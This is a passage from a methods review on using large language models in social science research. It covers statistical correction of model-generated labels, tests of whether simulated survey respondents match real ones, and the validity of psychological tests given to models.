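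Chew and Williams suggest hand-coding 10% to 20% of the items and having the expert review 10% to 25% of those. These percentages suit datasets about as large as theirs. In a set of 2,000 posts, the expert would review only 20 at the lower percentages.

Correcting model labels with human ones can't fix a codebook that leaves out something important. Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raise an outcome, such as the vote against a government, and violent ones sharply lower it. The researcher's theory is about peaceful protests, but her codebook doesn't distinguish them from violent ones. Even with 1,000 human labels applied exactly as the codebook required, DSL gave a biased estimate, because the coders and the LLM were both measuring protests of either kind. With a complete codebook, the estimate was unbiased.

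Egami and colleagues built DSL for studies in which the label is the outcome, such as research on which posts are more offensive. If the label is an explanatory variable, as in a study of whether offensive posts attract more replies, the researcher needs an adapted version. DSL also corrects only the estimate and leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a platform that used them to remove offensive posts would still remove the harmless ones the model mislabeled.

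### Open-ended tasks

PPI and DSL both need a correct label for each sampled text. Halterman and Keith therefore leave out subjective and interpretive tasks, for which no single label is correct.

Researchers can sometimes get around this by correcting a score instead. For the 200 nurse interviews, a model judge could rate every summary for faithfulness while human readers rated a random 50. The same formula would then estimate the average rating the readers would have given all 200. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies PPI to evaluation this way, with automatic metrics in place of the LLM's labels.

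The correction would also make scores from strict and lenient judges easier to compare. A judge that scores everything too low also does so in the human-rated sample, so the correction would remove most of the difference between judges.

The result would still be an average over readers, so it could hide an objection raised by a few of them, such as the former nurses in the earlier example. There is also no average to correct when a researcher uses an LLM to draft a single interpretation of all 200 interviews.

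## Testing models that stand in for study participants

Nobody can mark a simulated participant's answer right or wrong, whereas researchers can correct a model's label for a post because human coders can decide what the label should be. So if a researcher has an LLM answer a job satisfaction survey as nurses would, she has to compare the simulated nurses as a group with a group of real ones.

A matching average is not enough. Suppose 100 real and 100 simulated nurses answer like this:

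| Satisfaction | Real nurses | Simulated nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 (very high) | 20 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.45 |

The means are identical, but 40 real nurses chose 1 or 2, compared with only 10 simulated nurses. A hospital that relied on the simulation would badly underestimate how many of its nurses were unhappy. Most of the top models in BehaviorBench had a milder form of the same problem.

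A full comparison covers at least five properties:

| Property | What the researcher would check |
|---|---|
| Averages | Is mean satisfaction the same? |
| Spread | Are as many simulated nurses very unhappy? |
| Subgroup differences | Is the gap between rural and urban nurses the same size? |
| Relations between variables | Is the link between long shifts and wanting to quit equally strong? |
| Responses to treatment | Does news of a pay rise change the answers by the same amount? |

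Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) that a model must get different things right for different uses. A pilot study may need only the direction of an effect. Working out how many people to recruit also requires the effect's size and the spread of answers. A study with no human participants needs everything in the table.

### Algorithmic fidelity and the first objections

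The idea of testing simulated samples this way goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They argued that GPT-3 had many biases rather than one, and that describing a person in the prompt could bring out the attitudes of that person's group. They defined algorithmic fidelity as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups.

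Silicon sampling takes the backgrounds of real survey respondents, turns each into a short first-person story and has the model answer as that person. This corrects for the mix of people who write on the internet. Suppose 60% of a model's simulated voters under 40 support a candidate, compared with 40% of older ones. If 80% of the training text came from people under 40, the model without these stories might put support at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. If only 40% of real voters are under 40, a silicon sample that matches their ages gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%. The correction works only if the model's figure for each age group is accurate.

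Argyle and colleagues set four criteria:

- Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the person's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the background in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related as they are in human data.

In one test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Readers thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This meets the first criterion, but answers can be believable and still too alike, as the 80 simulated nurses who chose 3 could each be believable individually. The fourth criterion is more demanding, but the article set no numerical thresholds and relied on repeated support from different data sets.

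The evidence for the fourth criterion came from GPT-3 predicting one missing answer at a time from a person's real answers to other questions, which is easier than simulating a whole survey. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), models filled in an entire blank questionnaire. A simple classifier could tell their answers from those in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, more than 99% of the time.

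In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo simulate 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) and rate their warmth towards various groups from 0 to 100. The simulated averages were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied less. Simulated Democrats also liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, so the simulation overstated hostility in the country.

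To show the consequences, Bisbee and colleagues planned a hypothetical study of whether partisan hostility had grown since 2012. They measured hostility as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party.

| | Human data | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the gap | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| People needed for an 80% chance of detecting the growth | 129 | 16 |

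A researcher who trusted the simulation and recruited 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the growth found in the human data.

The model was worse at reproducing relations between variables. When Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on both data sets, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign. The model also changed during the study. In a simpler version of the test that used the same prompt each time, a rating of 20 in April 2023 corresponded on average to about 23 in June and 34 in July.

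### What newer models get right and wrong

ChatGPT 3.5 is old, but newer models still have its main faults. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on a 68-question survey of Lithuanian employees about attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance. Each model received the profiles of 100 real respondents, including age, job and education, and answered as those people. A combined score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the results resembled the full human survey in distributions, correlations, reliability, group differences and indirect effects.

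| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The 100 people themselves | 0.89 |
| A statistical model fitted to 163 other employees | 0.82 |
| The best LLM | 0.81 |

The statistical model, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how often people chose each answer and how their answers correlate. It has no information about what the questions mean. It needs human data, so it can't help a researcher who has none. But the best of 37 LLMs produced answers no more realistic than those the copula could generate from 163 completed questionnaires.

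The LLMs reproduced some subgroup differences well. Changing a simulated person's role between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. The LLMs did worse on relations between variables. Seven indirect effects, in which one attitude would influence an outcome through another, were absent from the human data, but four of them were significant in the simulated data. Regressions fitted to simulated answers also predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average would have.

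This was one survey of 263 people, taken during a lockdown in 2020, and the models ran with as little reasoning as possible. More reasoning clearly changed the answers of only one of the six models tested for this, so the low-reasoning setting probably doesn't explain the main result.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in South Korea. The models were unlikely to have seen this data in training. They reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But for the quantity people bought, no model matched the human distribution better than a baseline that ignored the conditions and copied the overall distribution of human answers.

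Two studies of US opinion were also unfavourable. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that a simulated sample did not reproduce the response patterns of 2,000 adults on either political or non-political questions. They wrote for Verasight, which has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people. But Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found weak results for subgroups when they compared 18 models with a large election survey. Even *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which presents a new way to simulate respondents, cautions against using simulations instead of surveying people.

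Whether an LLM's answers appear to match those of human participants can depend on how researchers measure the distance between the two distributions, as *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found with surveys of security experts. If 100 experts split 60, 30, 9 and 1 over four options, and an LLM's 100 answers split 55, 27, 8 and 10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A chi-square test, which divides each squared difference by the human count and adds the results, gives about 82, well above the 7.8 threshold for a significant mismatch. Nearly all of the 82 comes from the last option. Jensen–Shannon divergence suits a study of what most experts think, but it would miss a large error in a study of minority views.

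Simulated responses to treatment look more promising at first. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large comparisons. In one, real and simulated effects from 70 survey experiments correlated at about 0.85. In the other, LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 psychology and management experiments. In both comparisons, the simulated effects were too large on average.

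The second comparison also found that up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. Suppose a researcher used a model with both of these rates to screen 100 hypotheses, of which 30 were true. It would support about 24 of the true ones and 58 of the false ones. Only about 30% of the supported hypotheses would be true, the same as if she had picked them at random. The two rates are the highest found across several models, so there may be no single model with both. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects. Still, researchers learn little from a high success rate on known effects unless they also know the false alarm rate.

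### How analytic choices change simulated results

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, all of them defensible. He varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model saw the questions all at once, one scale at a time, or one at a time.

The questions measured belief in a just world, meaning the belief that people get what they deserve, and gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Among the real people, the two correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate simulation used GPT-3.5, and changing only its temperature gave these results:

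| Temperature | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by 0.26, only slightly more. So this study can't establish which simulation was most accurate. But every simulation used the same 85 people, so differences between people can't explain why the simulations produced different results.

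A setup that did well on one property often did badly on another. Setups that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be less accurate about the correlation between the two scales. A researcher therefore can't rely on one generally realistic setup for every question.

Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' test of predicting one missing answer, using 500 ANES respondents. He measured how strongly each pair of survey items was associated in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two sets of figures. The correlation for GPT-3 in the original study was 0.72. Of Cummins's 66 setups, 53 gave usable results, with correlations ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried only one setup could have concluded that silicon samples work well or that they hardly work at all, depending on the setup.

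He recommends that researchers decide in advance which property the simulation must reproduce and how closely, then choose the setup on one half of the human data and test it on the other. In his own trial on the 85-person study, the best setup closely matched the human data in the first half, with a correlation of 0.169 compared with 0.165, but not in the second, where it gave −0.02 compared with 0.357. With 500 people, the best setup's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

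This procedure needs human data, which undercuts the main reason for simulating people. Cummins suggests that researchers first ask whether they could use the time to collect the real data instead.

### Exploratory and confirmatory uses

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using simulations to decide what to study and using them as evidence about people. In exploratory research, a researcher might simulate nurses' responses to 20 versions of a message, drop the versions that seem confusing or ineffective, and test the best three on real nurses. Mistakes in the simulation do less harm here because the conclusion is still based on human answers. But she may drop the version that would have worked best, and she would never learn this from the human study.

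Small effects are a particular problem. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, an LLM correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 causal effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Because many effects in social science are small, Hullman and colleagues recommend that labs publish their simulated results alongside the human ones. Over time, this would show how far to trust rankings based on simulations in each field.

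For confirmatory research, which tests a specific hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues reject what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that an LLM resembles people in one setting, then use it without human data in a related one. This would give valid results only if the researcher met two conditions, which Hullman and colleagues take from work by Ludwig and other economists.

The first is that there must be no contamination, which few researchers can verify when they use a commercial model. One solution is to define every scenario of interest beforehand, such as all combinations of player numbers and budgets in an economic game, and test a random sample of them on people. The researcher can then estimate how accurately the LLM predicts behaviour in the remaining scenarios, even if it has memorised some of them.

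The second condition is that the LLM's errors don't distort the quantity she wants to estimate. If an LLM predicts charity donations $2 too high for one party's supporters and $2 too low for the other's, its errors average zero but add a false $4 gap between the parties, much as prompt B created a false gap between politics and sports posts. To rule this out, she would need human answers to the same question, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary.

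This standard is strict, since psychologists often generalise from students to other adults without proof that the two groups behave alike. But a simulation adds another source of error, and Cummins's results suggest that this error can change with the temperature or the prompt. By 2025, Argyle and colleagues themselves held that an LLM's success on one task does not show that it will succeed on another. Past success is a reason to try an LLM in a pilot study, but it is not enough evidence for a confirmatory study.

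Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine human and simulated answers through a statistical correction such as prediction-powered inference. So far, this has done little to reduce the number of human answers needed. One study added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have been. By the formula in the previous section, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated decisions. A second study, based on two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

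Better models may improve on this, but only up to a point, because people's answers to the same question vary between occasions, and knowing someone's view on one issue may be little help in predicting their view on another. Labels for texts are usually more predictable, so the same corrections can save far more work in labeling.

### Psychological tests given to models

Other researchers give LLMs psychological tests to learn about the LLMs themselves. A personality questionnaire might ask whether the respondent is talkative. Psychologists trust such questions because people's answers are consistent with their answers to related questions and help predict their behavior. An LLM might answer "yes" because its training rewarded a friendly tone or included the questionnaire with typical answers. Its answer might then be unrelated to how much it writes.

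In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of construct equivalence, meaning whether a trait is the same thing in an LLM as in a person. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people, because a question can mean different things to different groups. They can test for this, and their problem is milder because all the respondents are people.

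Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean only a systematic pattern in an LLM's answers, and they avoid claiming that LLMs have personalities. On this reading, a high extraversion score means the LLM answers the questionnaire as an extravert would. That can be useful to know about a chatbot, but researchers still disagree about whether such tests detect anything more stable than imitation.

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, adapted seven requirements from professional standards for human testing and applied them to 25 studies. Three of the requirements show how much was missing:

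| Requirement | Studies that took any step to meet it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Reliability: scores are stable across repeated or reworded tests | 12 |
| Validity: the test measures the intended trait in an LLM | 7 |
| Non-disclosure: the test is not in the training data | 9 |

The studies date from 2022 and 2023, so practice may have improved. Löhn and colleagues agreed on the ratings in meetings, so there is no measure of how consistently independent raters would have applied the criteria. But the gap for validity is large, and a study that took a step toward meeting the requirement did not necessarily meet it.

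Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by asking what someone will expect to find in a container with a misleading label. One researcher took GPT-4's success on such a task as a sign that it had this ability. Another found that trivial changes to the task could make an LLM fail. A child who understood false beliefs should cope with most such changes, so passing the standard version is weaker evidence of this ability in an LLM than in a child.

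### What R.U.Psycho and MacBehaviour standardise

The Python package R.U.Psycho, described in *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), makes tests of models as study participants easier to repeat by keeping the whole experiment in one configuration file. The file lists the models, the prompt template, the simulated people and the questionnaire with its permitted answers. The software puts the questions to the models, removes refusals, matches each reply to an answer option and exports the data. Another team can run the same file or change only the model.

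MacBehaviour (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) is an R package that works with more than 60 models and records the probabilities of the tokens in their replies. It requires researchers to specify whether each question starts a new conversation or follows the earlier ones. In one experiment, a model completes sentences about people with invented names such as "Pelcra" and "Pelcrad", and the researcher checks whether it calls them "she" or "he". If all the sentences are in one conversation, the model's first answer can influence the next. Duan and colleagues note that earlier studies often didn't report whether questions shared a conversation, which made their results hard to compare.

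Neither package establishes what a test measures, and Schelb and colleagues state that they do not set guidelines for such experiments. In one of their demonstrations, larger versions of the Qwen 2.5 model scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Larger models may really behave more cooperatively, or they may just be better at recognising which answers sound good. Rerunning the same file can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could instead give the models tasks in which cooperating puts them at a disadvantage and see whether the questionnaire scores predict their behaviour.

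Repeatability can be misleading. Löhn and colleagues point out that a model set to give the same output every time has perfect reliability on a repeated test, whatever the test measures. Rewording the questions is a better check, but a model can also answer those consistently for the wrong reason. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, 23 of the 31 models that took the survey repeatedly were at least as consistent as people, based on a published figure, but the employees they simulated still did not match real ones.
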